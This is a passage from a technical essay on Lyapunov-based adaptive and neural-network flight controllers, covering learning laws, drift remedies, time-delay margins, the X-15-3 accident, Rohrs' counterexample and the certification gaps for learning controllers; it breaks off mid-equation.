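In flight control, engineers have no data on the next failure before it happens. Suppose damage leaves the actuator in the example plant with a twentieth of its normal effect. To recover from even a small deviation, the loop now needs $g$ between 4 and 44. Learning from errors may well push $g$ toward that range, but the region that engineers certified for the undamaged plant caps $g$ at 2.1, where the state grows by about 10 percent per step.

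## Learning rules derived from a Lyapunov function

The proofs so far start with a network, or a set of permitted weights, and look for a $V$ that falls. Adaptive control, the study of self-adjusting controllers, often works in the opposite order. Engineers first choose $V$ by adding a measure of the tracking error (the gap between actual and desired motion) to a measure of the error in the weights. Then they work out which learning law makes this $V$ fall. The proof is algebra instead of a computer search, so its length is the same for a network with ten weights as for one with 10,000. Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, write that adaptive control became popular only around 1980, when researchers obtained important guarantees of closed-loop stability.

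A stability guarantee is useful because networks in control loops can be unstable. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) reports that only 36 of 100 simulated runs of such networks were stable.

### A learning law for one unknown number

The simplest case has one state $x$ and one learned number, the controller's gain $k$. It is easiest to follow in continuous time, where $dx/dt$ is the rate at which $x$ changes per second. The plant and the controller are

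$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u, \qquad u = -kx$$

and the engineer doesn't know $a$. Together they give $dx/dt = (a-k)x$. If the engineer wants deviations to die out at a rate of 1 per second, the ideal gain is $k^* = a + 1$, which turns the loop into $dx/dt = -x$. Since $a$ is unknown, so is $k^*$.

Now choose $V$, with a learning rate $\gamma$ that the engineer is free to set:

$$V = \frac{1}{2}x^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}(k-k^*)^2$$

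Nobody can compute this $V$ in flight, because it contains $k^*$. It is needed only for the proof. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = (a-k)x^2 + \frac{1}{\gamma}(k-k^*)\frac{dk}{dt}$$

Because $a = k^* - 1$, the factor $a-k$ equals $-1-(k-k^*)$, and the expression becomes

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -x^2 + (k-k^*)\left[\frac{1}{\gamma}\frac{dk}{dt} - x^2\right]$$

The engineer doesn't know whether $k-k^*$ is positive or negative, so the only safe choice is to make the bracket zero. That gives the learning law:

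$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma x^2 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = -x^2$$

The unknown terms cancel, and the law uses only the measured state. Since $V$ never rises, $x$ and $k$ both stay bounded. The integral of $x^2$ over all time can't exceed the starting value of $V$, and the rate of change of $x$ is bounded, so $x$ goes to zero.

Suppose $a = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, with $x = 2$ and $k = 0$ at the start. The ideal gain is 2. In this case the equations can be solved exactly, and they give $x^2 = 4 + 2k - k^2$ and $V = 4 - k$:

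| Gain $k$ | State $x$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.24 | 0 | 0.76 |

The state first moves away from zero because the gain is too small to stabilize the plant, but $V$ falls throughout. When the gain reaches its ideal value of 2, the state is still 2, so the gain keeps rising. It settles at $1+\sqrt{5}$ (about 3.24), and $V$ levels off at 0.76 because the gain error never disappears.

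The final gain depends on where the system started, as well as on the plant. From $x = 0.1$ and $k = 1.2$, the gain settles at 1.22. The state still goes to zero, but its decay rate approaches 0.22 per second instead of the desired 1. The proof guarantees that the state returns to zero, but not that the learner finds the right gain or that the state returns at the desired rate.

The learning law doesn't use $a$, but a numerical bound on the state depends on it. With $a = 1$, $V$ starts at 4, so $|x|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83. If the engineer knows only that $a$ lies between 0 and 3, then $k^*$ could be 4, $V$ could start at 10, and the bound rises to 4.47.

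### When the data reveal the right weights

In the example, learning stops because the data run out. Once $x$ is zero, every gain gives the same command and the same motion, so nothing can tell a gain of 3.24 from a gain of 2. The data would have to keep varying for the weights to converge to their true values. Control engineers call this condition persistent excitation. For a learner with several weights, let $\mu(t)$ be the list of signals that the weights multiply. The condition is that, for some window length $T$ and some $\alpha > 0$,

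$$\int_t^{t+T} \mu\,\mu^{T}\,d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I \qquad\text{for every } t$$

(The raised $T$ turns a column into a row.) The condition requires every window of time to supply at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of weights. In the one-gain example, the integral is of $x^2$ and totals 3.24 over all time. Later windows therefore contribute almost nothing, and the condition fails.

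Learning more weights requires more varied data. In the earlier example of a plant with two unknown coefficients, recordings made under a single controller revealed only a combination of the two. Patil (2026), in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow*, points out that, in general, one scalar measurement can give information about at most one direction in weight space. Patil also shows that, if the measurement noise is Gaussian, the integral above is proportional to the standard statistical measure of information.

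The condition is awkward to meet in practice. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) say in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* that engineers usually disturb the system on purpose at the start, to move it away from equilibrium. That may be acceptable for a test drone, but few pilots would want it in an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing. Rysdyk and Calise consider the condition very hard to meet for all but the simplest networks.

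A method called concurrent learning avoids the need for constant variety by storing informative data and reusing them. In the example, a single record from the start is enough. With $x = 2$, $u = 0$ and a measured $dx/dt$ of 2, the plant's equation gives $a = 1$ and an ideal gain of 2. The learning law can then include a pull towards that value:

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = x^2 + (2-k), \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = -x^2 - (k-2)^2$$

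Now $V$ keeps falling until both errors are zero. But the stored record can go out of date. If damage changes $a$ to 5, the record keeps pulling the gain towards 2, and the state settles at 1.73 instead of zero. So a learner with this kind of memory needs a way to discard old data after a failure.

Full networks can also track a target well with a poor model of the plant, so tracking error alone does not show how accurate the model is. *Lyapunov-Based Kolmogorov-Arnold Network (KAN) Adaptive Control* (2025) compares three types of network on the same simulated plant, over 20 runs. All three tracked the target about equally well, but one estimated the plant's unknown dynamics 18 to 20 percent more accurately than the other two.

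### From one gain to a network

For an aircraft, Emami and colleagues split the dynamics into a part the designers know and a part $\Delta(x)$ they don't, which includes modelling errors and damage:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) + B(x)\,u + \Delta(x)$$

A network estimates $\Delta$, and the controller subtracts the estimate. In the basic version only the output weights learn, so the estimate is $\hat W^{T}\mu(x)$, where $\mu(x)$ contains the outputs of the hidden neurons. With a tracking error $e$ and a feedback gain $k_1$, the command is

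$$u = B^{-1}\left(-F - \hat W^{T}\mu + \frac{dx_d}{dt} - k_1 e\right)$$

where $x_d$ is the desired motion. The Lyapunov function has the same two parts as before, half the squared tracking error plus the squared weight error divided by $2\gamma$. The same cancellation gives the learning law

$$\frac{d\hat W}{dt} = \gamma\,\mu(x)\,e$$

The tracking error serves as a teacher signal in this method, as it did for the second-generation F-15 network, and the proof depends on it. Emami and colleagues nevertheless call the method unsupervised, because nobody gives the network examples of correct outputs.

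A finite network can't usually match $\Delta$ exactly. Even with the best possible weights $W^*$, some approximation error $\varepsilon$ is left, and the result for a single error variable is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -k_1e^2 + e\,\varepsilon$$

This is certain to be negative only when $|e|$ is larger than $|\varepsilon|/k_1$. The error is therefore no longer guaranteed to converge to zero, only to enter a band of known size and stay there, a weaker guarantee called ultimate boundedness. If $|\varepsilon|$ is never more than 0.1 and $k_1$ is 20, the threshold $|\varepsilon|/k_1$ is at most 0.005.

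Much of the tracking accuracy comes from the feedback gain. Emami and colleagues simulated NASA's Generic Transport Model, a computer model of a fixed-wing aircraft, in a 10-knot wind, using a network with 20 hidden neurons and a gain of 18. The average error in each of the three rotation rates was at most 0.00032, while the average error in the network's estimate of $\Delta$ was 0.018. When the errors change slowly, the tracking error is roughly the estimation error divided by the gain. A gain of 18 would therefore keep the tracking error small even if the estimate were mediocre.

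Emami and colleagues conclude from the formula for $dV/dt$ that the tracking error is bounded, but their argument has a gap, because the weight errors can grow inside the band and so $V$ can rise there. They also warn that the weights can drift indefinitely. Rysdyk and Calise's proof for the plain law likewise needs persistent excitation to keep the weights bounded when the approximation is imperfect.

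The one-gain example drifts if we add a constant disturbance of 1, such as a steady crosswind, so that $dx/dt = ax + u + 1$. The state then settles near $1/(k-1)$ instead of zero, and since $dk/dt = x^2$, the gain never stops rising. The gain is about 23 after an hour and about 49 after ten hours, while the state shrinks to 0.045 and then to 0.02. The tracking therefore appears to keep improving, but high gains make a loop less tolerant of delay, and a monitor that measured only the tracking error would give no warning of this.

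### Three ways to stop the drift

The three standard remedies all change the learning law. Sigma-modification adds a leak that constantly pulls the weights towards zero, at a rate set by a small number $\sigma$. E-modification multiplies that leak by the size of the tracking error, so that it fades as the error fades. Projection, familiar from the earlier examples, adds no leak but stops the weights at a fixed limit. With $\sigma = 0.01$, and a limit of 5 for projection, the example ends up as follows:

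| Learning law for $k$ | Ends at, without disturbance | With a constant disturbance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: $x^2$ | $x = 0$, $k = 3.24$ | $x$ near 0.045 and $k$ near 23 after an hour, still drifting |
| Sigma-modification: $x^2 - \sigma k$ | $x = 0.1$, $k = 1$ | $x = 0.23$, $k = 5.3$ |
| E-modification: $x^2 - \sigma\lvert x\rvert k$ | $x = 0$, $k = 3.21$ | $x = 0.105$, $k = 10.5$ |
| Projection: $x^2$, with $k \le 5$ | $x = 0$, $k = 3.24$ | $x = 0.25$, $k = 5$ |

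All three stop the drift, but each has a drawback. Sigma-modification makes the gain decay even when stability depends on it. Without a disturbance, the state first shrinks almost to zero, and then nothing offsets the decay. The gain falls from about 3.2 to below 1 in roughly two minutes, where the plant is unstable again and the state starts to grow from its tiny remaining value. The state peaks near 0.85 about five minutes after the start, before the gain recovers. Smaller bursts follow until the state settles at 0.1. Noise in a real system would probably trigger the first burst sooner and make it smaller.

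The leak does close the gap in the proof. With sigma-modification and no disturbance,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -x^2 - \sigma(k-k^*)k \;\le\; -\sigma V + \frac{\sigma}{2}(k^*)^2$$

so $V$ ends up no higher than $(k^*)^2/2$, which is 2 here, and $|x|$ ends up no higher than 2. A slower target rate of decay in the proof brings this down to about 1. That seems far too cautious for a state that settles at 0.1, but it is fairly close to the burst of 0.85. Making $\sigma$ smaller reduces the final error but not this bound.

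In Patil's account of adaptive control, the leak has the same effect as adding a penalty on large weights to the learning objective. This gives the learner a single preferred answer even when the data don't contain enough information to determine one, but it also moves that answer away from the true one.

E-modification avoids forgetting when the error is zero. But its leak is strongest when the error is large, which is also when the learner most needs its weights. Rysdyk and Calise use it in their tiltrotor controller, and let the leak pull the weights towards pre-trained values instead of zero. That seems sensible when there is a good model of the undamaged aircraft.

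Projection doesn't affect learning inside the limit, but engineers have to know beforehand where the ideal weights could be. If damage raised $a$ to 6, a gain capped at 5 could not stabilise the plant, and the proof wouldn't apply because it assumes that the ideal weights lie within the limit.

A fourth remedy, the dead zone, switches learning off whenever the error is small. In the example with a disturbance, a dead zone for $|x|$ below 0.25 would stop the gain at 5, as the cap does. Emami and colleagues report that the second phase of NASA's F-15 programme added dead zones and a factor that shrinks the weights during updates.

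### Learning in one layer, then in all of them

Rysdyk and Calise applied the method to the XV-15, a tiltrotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. Engineers would normally use gain scheduling for such an aircraft. Their controller instead used a linear model of a single operating point, slow flight in helicopter configuration. A neural network learned to cancel the model's errors elsewhere. In simulation, the pitch response was clearly better than with the original gain-scheduled system, and it was equally good at other operating points, including aeroplane flight at 35,000 feet. As the aircraft returned to its starting condition, the network's weights moved back towards their original values.

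They tried a network in which only the output weights learned and one with a learning hidden layer, and the two performed about equally well. The hidden layer makes the proof harder. The cancellation relies on the network's error being a known signal times the weight error, and this is no longer true for weights inside a curved function. The usual solution is to approximate the network by a straight line around its current weights $\hat\theta$:

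$$\Phi(x,\theta^*) = \Phi(x,\hat\theta) + J\,(\theta^*-\hat\theta) + \text{remainder}$$

$J$ contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight and replaces $\mu$ in the learning law. The proof treats the remainder as another disturbance.

The remainder is small only when the weights are already fairly close to their ideal values. For example, suppose a single neuron $\tanh(wx)$ has input $x = 1$ and an ideal weight of 2. If the current weight is 1.9, the remainder is about a tenth of the difference between the ideal and current outputs. If the current weight is 0, the linear approximation predicts a difference of 2 when the real one is 0.96, so the remainder is larger than the real difference. Proofs for hidden layers therefore need strong feedback, small initial errors, or both.

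Training the hidden layers may not be worth this trouble. Emami and colleagues used a simulated satellite to compare training only the output weights with training the hidden parameters too. Training both reduced the average tracking error by 40 percent. They write that the error in the network's estimate also fell, by 35 percent, but in their tables it rises from 0.0026 to 0.0039. Either the tables are wrong or the satellite tracked better with a worse estimate. They also found that the output weights' learning rate mattered far more than the hidden parameters' rate, and give this as the reason most research trains only the output weights.

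Several designs let only part of a deep network learn. Elkins and Fahimi (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Techniques for Online Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks in Dynamical Systems*, update only the last layer. They trained a network to predict an oscillator, changed one of the oscillator's parameters from 1 to 1.5, and updated the last layer during operation to correct the predictions. They prove that the prediction error reaches zero in a finite time if the rate of change of the network's inputs is known exactly. If that rate is noisy, they can prove only that the error is ultimately bounded.

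*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) picks one layer, not necessarily the last, to adapt after a fault. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) updates the output layer in real time and retrains the hidden layers in a parallel process, then copies them into the network in use. Its proof that the output weights converge requires sufficiently varied stored data after each change.

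Adapting a small fraction of a network's parameters can improve control. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a real quadrotor carried an extra 350 grams, which raised its mass by 35 percent. Adapting 100 parameters, about 1 percent of the network, improved position tracking by 21 percent on a figure-of-eight and 26 percent on a circle. These flights are evidence of better performance but do not prove stability.

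Other recent work adapts every layer. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* (2025) uses a $V$ that sums the weight errors of all layers. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random exploration to the weight updates and reduces it as learning progresses. Because of this randomness, its guarantee of ultimate boundedness holds only with a certain probability. The paper describes deep networks with fixed weights as lacking formal stability assurances, which may be true of the designs it cites but isn't true in general, as the verified controllers described earlier show.

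*Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious flight test. The controller used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a learning law for every layer. The network had more than 10,000 weights by the paper's formula, and they started at small random values, with no training beforehand. The law combines sigma-modification with projection. On a large outdoor quadrotor flying a figure-of-eight 15 metres long, the error peaked at about 1.5 metres and mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 metres after ten seconds. The root-mean-square error over the whole four-minute flight was 0.22 metres.

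This is an impressive result for an untrained network, but it is weaker evidence of stability than it might seem. The transformer sent velocity commands of at most 1.8 metres per second to a conventional autopilot, which kept the aircraft upright. Akbari and colleagues don't report a flight without the network, so we can't tell how much the network contributed.

They also say that the bounded error validates their theorem. But with the gains used in the flight, the theorem's formulas give an error bound of more than 100 metres, even with no approximation error or random disturbances. The bound is this large mainly because they set $\sigma$ to one millionth, so the leak barely limits the weight errors in the proof. An error of 0.3 metres is so far below the bound that it hardly tests the theorem.

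*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) extends the use of stored data to deep networks. Its method replays short recordings of motion, compares them with the network's predictions, and corrects all the weights. With noisy velocity measurements, it had the lowest median prediction error on three of four simulated tasks, while the error of an older kind of concurrent learning grew by up to eight times. With clean measurements, the results were more mixed. The method was best on a pendulum, and on two of the other tasks its error was at most 1.6 times that of the best alternative.

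The proof shows that the weight errors stay bounded, assuming that another controller keeps the plant's motion bounded. A flight-control proof would have to establish that the motion is bounded. For a related version of the method, the leak must also exceed a threshold that rises with how strongly curved the network is in its weights, so engineers can't make the bias it causes as small as they like. Patil also states that without excitation, no learning law can locate the weights more precisely than the limits set by projection.

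### What an assessor has to check

These proofs are short enough to check by hand, so most of an assessor's work is to decide whether their assumptions hold for the real aircraft.

- The learner needs an accurately measured error. Emami and colleagues' basic method assumes that sensors measure every state, and Rysdyk and Calise call this need a drawback of their own. A constant sensor error of 0.1 in the one-gain example has the same effect on learning as a constant disturbance, and makes the gain drift. A learner without any error signal has nothing to put in the first part of $V$.

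- The designers have to know the structure of the plant. In particular, Emami and colleagues' condition for an uncertain control effect requires the model to have its direction right and its size at more than half the true value. A control surface that has become weaker meets this condition, but one whose effect has reversed does not. If the command in the one-gain example acted in the opposite direction, the same learning law would send both $x$ and $k$ to infinity in 0.6 seconds.

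- The ideal weights must be constant, or at least change slowly, which *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* describes as a standard assumption. A sudden failure breaks it. Suppose the gain has settled at 3.24 and damage changes $a$ from 1 to 5. However small the state was at that moment, as long as it wasn't exactly zero, it grows to at least 1.76 before the gain catches up. $V$ falls again after the failure, but an assessor still has to ask whether the aircraft can survive the excursion.

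- Disturbances and approximation errors need known limits, and so do the ideal weights, if the proof is to give a band with a number attached. Rysdyk and Calise assume a known limit on the size of the ideal weights. For damage that nobody has seen before, any such limit is partly a guess.

- The aircraft has to stay in the region where the network can approximate $\Delta$ well. The proof should show this instead of assuming it, which usually means limiting both the starting errors and the pilot's commands. In Rysdyk and Calise's proof, larger commands leave less room for error, and may require slower learning.

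- The actuators have to respond as the model says. Shin (2005), in *Neural Network Based Adaptive Control for Nonlinear Dynamic Regimes*, uses a technique called pseudo-control hedging to stop a network from trying to learn its way around an actuator that has reached its limit.

- The computer must update quickly enough for the chosen learning rate, and there must be no significant delay in the loop. In continuous time, raising the learning rate in the example from 1 to 100 looks like an improvement, because the state then peaks at 2.002 instead of 2.24. If a computer runs the same law in ten steps per second, the state goes from 2 to 2.2, −6.4 and 49, and keeps growing.

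## When stability proofs for learning controllers fail in flight

A stability proof is about a set of equations, and no aircraft follows its equations exactly. The proof for the one-gain example assumes that the command $-kx$ takes effect immediately. In an aircraft the command arrives late, because sensors filter their readings, computers work in steps and actuators take time to move. With a delay of $\tau$ seconds and $a = 1$, the loop becomes

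$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(t) - k\,x(t-\tau)$$

Suppose the gain is frozen at some $k$ above 1. The loop is then stable up to a certain delay, at which it oscillates steadily with some frequency $\omega$. Substituting $x = e^{i\omega t}$ gives $k\cos\omega\tau = 1$ and $k\sin\omega\tau = \omega$, so the largest tolerable delay is

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\arccos(1/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-1}}$$

Control engineers call this the time-delay margin. It is about 0.60 seconds at a gain of 2, 0.41 at a gain of 3.24, and 0.15 at a gain of 10.

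Fast learning tends to use up this margin. Starting from $x = 2$ and $k = 0$ with no delay, the equations have an exact solution for any learning rate $\gamma$:

| Learning rate $\gamma$ | Largest state | Final gain | Time-delay margin at the final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.2 | 2.02 | 0.60 s |
| 0.1 | 3.74 | 2.18 | 0.56 s |
| 1 | 2.24 | 3.24 | 0.41 s |
| 10 | 2.02 | 7.40 | 0.20 s |
| 100 | 2.00 | 21.0 | 0.07 s |

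With the slowest learner, the state reaches 10 before the gain is large enough to stop its growth. Raising the learning rate from 1 to 100 lowers the peak by only a tenth, and with the resulting final gain the system tolerates less than a fifth as much delay.

The original proof gives no warning of this, because it holds for every learning rate. If we put the delay into the same calculation, with the same $V$ and the same learning law, the result is

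$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -x^2 + k\,x(t)\,\big[x(t) - x(t-\tau)\big]$$

The second term vanishes when there is no delay. Otherwise it grows with the gain, and it can make $V$ rise.

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, a frozen gain keeps the system stable only if it is between 1 and 2.54. If the state has been held at 2 and the learner starts from $k = 0$, the gain passes 2.54 in about half a second. The state then oscillates more and more widely, and each swing raises the gain further because this learning law can never lower it. With the same delay, a learner that starts from $x = 0.1$ and $k = 1.2$ hardly changes its gain, and the system stays stable.

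A flexible airframe causes similar trouble. Nguyen warns in *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation* that fast adaptation can make the command oscillate rapidly, which may excite bending motions that the design model doesn't include.

### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Its third airframe, the X-15-3, broke up on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

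The adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, had no neural network. It multiplied the error in each rotation rate by a variable gain and monitored its own output for oscillations that might signal instability. It lowered the gain when the oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain about as high as it could be without causing oscillations above that threshold. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, which had fixed gains, and noticed the benefit most during re-entry.

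On the fatal flight, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control during the climb, and Adams switched to backup systems. The aircraft's heading then began to drift. At its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the nose pointed 15 degrees right of the flight path, and on the way down the aircraft turned fully sideways and entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was left in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

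The accident investigation did not blame the controller alone. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket Plane Wins*, it found that technical and aerodynamic problems had added greatly to the pilot's workload, and that vertigo had contributed. Vertigo was its only explanation for why Adams didn't notice the drift. The board recommended a heading display in the ground control room. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* adds that the X-15-3 was also the only one of the three aircraft with advanced pilot displays, so a simple comparison with the other two can't isolate the effect of adaptive control.

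Four decades later, Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the flight in simulation. They modelled the aircraft's full motion and the MH-96, and replaced the pilot with a conventional controller that followed the planned altitude and speed. To represent the electrical disturbance, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand pitch-and-roll surface by 80 percent 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak, spun, and showed the limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the drift or the recovery from the spin.

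Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof, and the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre. Like Shin's hedging technique, the new controller's learning law excludes the part of the error caused by actuators reaching their limits. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The 80 percent loss is an assumption, and the history they worked from records only that the disturbance slightly degraded control. The new controller was also designed to handle this kind of failure, and the simulated pilot couldn't suffer from vertigo. The simulation does show that a sudden loss of control effectiveness could have produced much of what happened.

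The MH-96 adjusted its gains by a practical rule, so the X-15 crash isn't a case of a Lyapunov proof failing. The crash is still relevant to learners with a proof, because they can also push the gain towards a limit that their design model doesn't include. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller".

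### Rohrs' counterexample

By the early 1980s, adaptive controllers did have stability proofs. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein attacked these proofs directly in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). Their best-known example has a plant that the designers believe to be

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 2u$$

The real plant also contains a fast, well-damped second-order part, which hardly affects slow signals but delays fast ones. The controller is $u = k_r r - k_y y$, where $r$ is the command and $y$ is the output. Learning should adjust the gains $k_r$ and $k_y$ so that the output follows $dy/dt = -3y + 3r$. For the assumed plant, the ideal gains are $k_r = 1.5$ and $k_y = 1$.

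With the fast part included, the loop is stable for any frozen $k_y$ from 0 up to about 17. The ideal gain is about 17 times smaller than this limit, so a conventional controller with that gain would easily pass a stability review, but $k_y$ can still drift past the limit during learning.

One cause of this is a command that contains an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second. At that frequency the real plant lags by exactly half a cycle, so no finite pair of gains can make the loop reproduce the target motion. The error never disappears, and learning never stops. The other cause is a disturbance in the measured output, either an oscillation at any frequency or a constant offset. As in the earlier example with a constant sensor error, the learner keeps changing its gains in response to an error it can't remove.

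Designers can filter a 16.1 rad/s oscillation out of the commands, since it is much faster than anything the simple model describes, but they can't be sure of removing every small offset from a sensor.

Later methods changed the learning law or the path from the learner to the actuators. E-modification (1987), the error-dependent leak described earlier, stops the indefinite drift. But a leak or a cap prevents instability only if it keeps $k_y$ well below 17. That number depends on the dynamics the designers left out, so they need at least a rough limit on those dynamics.

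L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan published in the 2000s, passes the learned command through a low-pass filter. The filter keeps most of the rapid oscillation from reaching the actuators, so the learner can adapt quickly, but it also delays corrections that need to be fast. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School validated a "much more robust" adaptive controller from the University of Illinois, designed to work on any fly-by-wire aircraft.

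### The second-generation F-15 flights

NASA's second-generation F-15 network used a learning law based on Rysdyk and Calise's, so it had both a teacher signal and a supporting Lyapunov argument. In the main failure test, software held one stabilator (half of the moving tailplane) still while pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, both with learning on and with it off.

John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B IFCS Project* (2007) that learning generally improved the pitch response, but that the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's mistimed corrections reinforce the motion they are meant to stop.

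In another test, the software suddenly made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth reported in 2008 that learning improved the stability margins and made the aircraft follow its target motion more closely. But the weights kept changing as long as the pilot was manoeuvring, and Bosworth concluded that convergence needed improvement. The programme's dead zones and shrinking weights are both ways to restrain this continual change.

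The roll oscillation points to a gap in the usual proof, which treats the pilot's command as an outside input of limited size. A real pilot reacts to the aircraft's motion, which creates a second feedback loop that the proof leaves out. The pilot is also learning how the damaged aircraft responds while the network changes that response. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) lists the F-15 oscillations as an example of this interaction and argues that adaptive control can't mature unless engineers include the human in the analysis.

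### The safety case for adaptation

Damage can make a fixed controller unstable too, so these failures don't show that a fixed controller is always safer. In the delayed example, suppose the delay is 0.1 seconds and damage leaves the actuator with a twentieth of its normal effect. The healthy plant needs a gain between 1 and about 15, and the damaged one needs a gain between 20 and about 300, so no fixed gain stabilizes both.

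Gain scheduling can handle damage that engineers foresee and the aircraft can detect. Jacklin points out that upsets, control-surface failures and structural damage come in infinitely many forms, so nobody can store settings for all of them. For such cases, Jacklin considers it more efficient to fix the controller's structure and let it learn the parameter values.

In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari compared the same conventional controller with and without a learning network in simulations of a damaged wing. The network reduced the largest disturbance in roll rate by a factor of about five or more. It helped yaw at least as much, but pitch changed much less.

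In the same example, if the learner raises its gain above 20 during a temporary actuator fault, the plant becomes unstable when the actuator recovers, and the plain learning law can't lower the gain again. A safety case for adaptation therefore has to cover recovery from a fault as well as the fault itself. It also has to include the many flights on which nothing breaks, because learning that saves a few damaged aircraft could still cause more deaths overall if it occasionally destabilises healthy ones.

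Restricting when the controller may learn can reduce that risk. Jacklin asks whether adaptive software should always be active or should wait for the pilot to enable it. If it waits, an authority might certify it as a pilot aid, at a lower safety category. As a partial precedent, Jacklin cites a Cirrus autopilot with a wings-level button, which could recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. That autopilot doesn't learn, but its approval shows that a recovery function can be certified as a pilot-controlled tool.

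### What nobody could measure

Jacklin's 2008 review examined what evidence an authority would need to approve a learning controller and found several pieces missing. Nguyen's 2018 presentation lists largely the same gaps and reports that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace.

The first gap is the lack of a measure of how close the system is to instability. Conventional controllers have two standard measures: the gain margin, which is the factor by which the loop's gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin, which is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle. Jacklin argues that these terms lose their meaning when the gains keep changing. A Lyapunov proof doesn't replace them because, as Nguyen notes, it can't predict how far the system is from instability.

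Even for a frozen gain, an assessor who checks only the gain and phase margins can approve a change that makes the loop less tolerant of delay. In the one-gain example without delay, the gain margin is infinite at every stable setting. Raising the gain from 2 to 10 increases the phase margin from 60 to 84 degrees but reduces the time-delay margin by three quarters.

The second gap is the lack of proof that learning converges within a useful time. A Lyapunov proof shows where the system ends up, but usually not when. If the one-gain example starts with no gain and a state of one millionth, the state grows for about 14 seconds and peaks near 1 before the learner brings it back. If the state starts at one trillionth, it grows for about 28 seconds and again peaks near 1. The proof covers both cases but sets no upper limit on how long this takes.

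It can also be unclear which weights the learner should converge to. Jacklin gives the example of two accelerometers on a wing that measure the same acceleration. A network can divide the weight between them in countless ways with the same result, so a test can't compare the learned weights with a single correct answer. The learner may also diverge once the controller is working well, because the controller's commands then barely change and the learner may start fitting its weights to measurement noise.

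Test coverage is the third gap. Testing every combination of five values for each of three parameters takes 125 simulations (Jacklin gives 243, having swapped the base and the exponent). Ten parameters would take nearly ten million, not counting variations in the learner's weights and starting states. Jacklin also mentions that certification often requires failure rates below one in a billion. To show this with 95 percent confidence by random testing alone, engineers would need about three billion representative trials without a failure.

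NASA's RASCLE tool searches more efficiently by changing the simulated conditions in the direction that reduces stability fastest. Such a search is a good way to find failures, but finding none doesn't prove there are none.

Learning also undermines a common form of redundancy. Safety-critical systems often run two different programs that should agree, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. Two different learners may disagree on the way to the same final state even if neither has a fault. Jacklin also worries that few engineers can follow a Lyapunov proof, and that certifying officials may therefore give even a correct one little credit.

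### Margins and modified learning laws

The time-delay margin is a natural candidate for the missing measure, because engineers can estimate it for any controller by adding delay in simulation until the loop becomes unstable. Nguyen shows that it shrinks as the learning rate rises, which agrees with the table above. But a learner's margin also depends on the starting conditions and manoeuvres, and means little when stated without them. In the one-gain example, a delay of 0.5 seconds was harmless from one starting point and disastrous from another.

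Engineers can measure some stability margins in flight. For the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle, NASA engineers added small test movements to the elevator and rudder commands and calculated the margins from the response in real time. The results agreed well with the simulation. Jacklin suggests extending the method to adaptive controllers, although a margin measured in steady flight would apply only to the controller's current weights.

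Optimal control modification, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2008, aims to keep a margin even when learning is fast. It adds a leak that grows with the square of the signals driving the learning. In the one-gain example, the learning law becomes

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma x^2\,(1 - \nu k)$$

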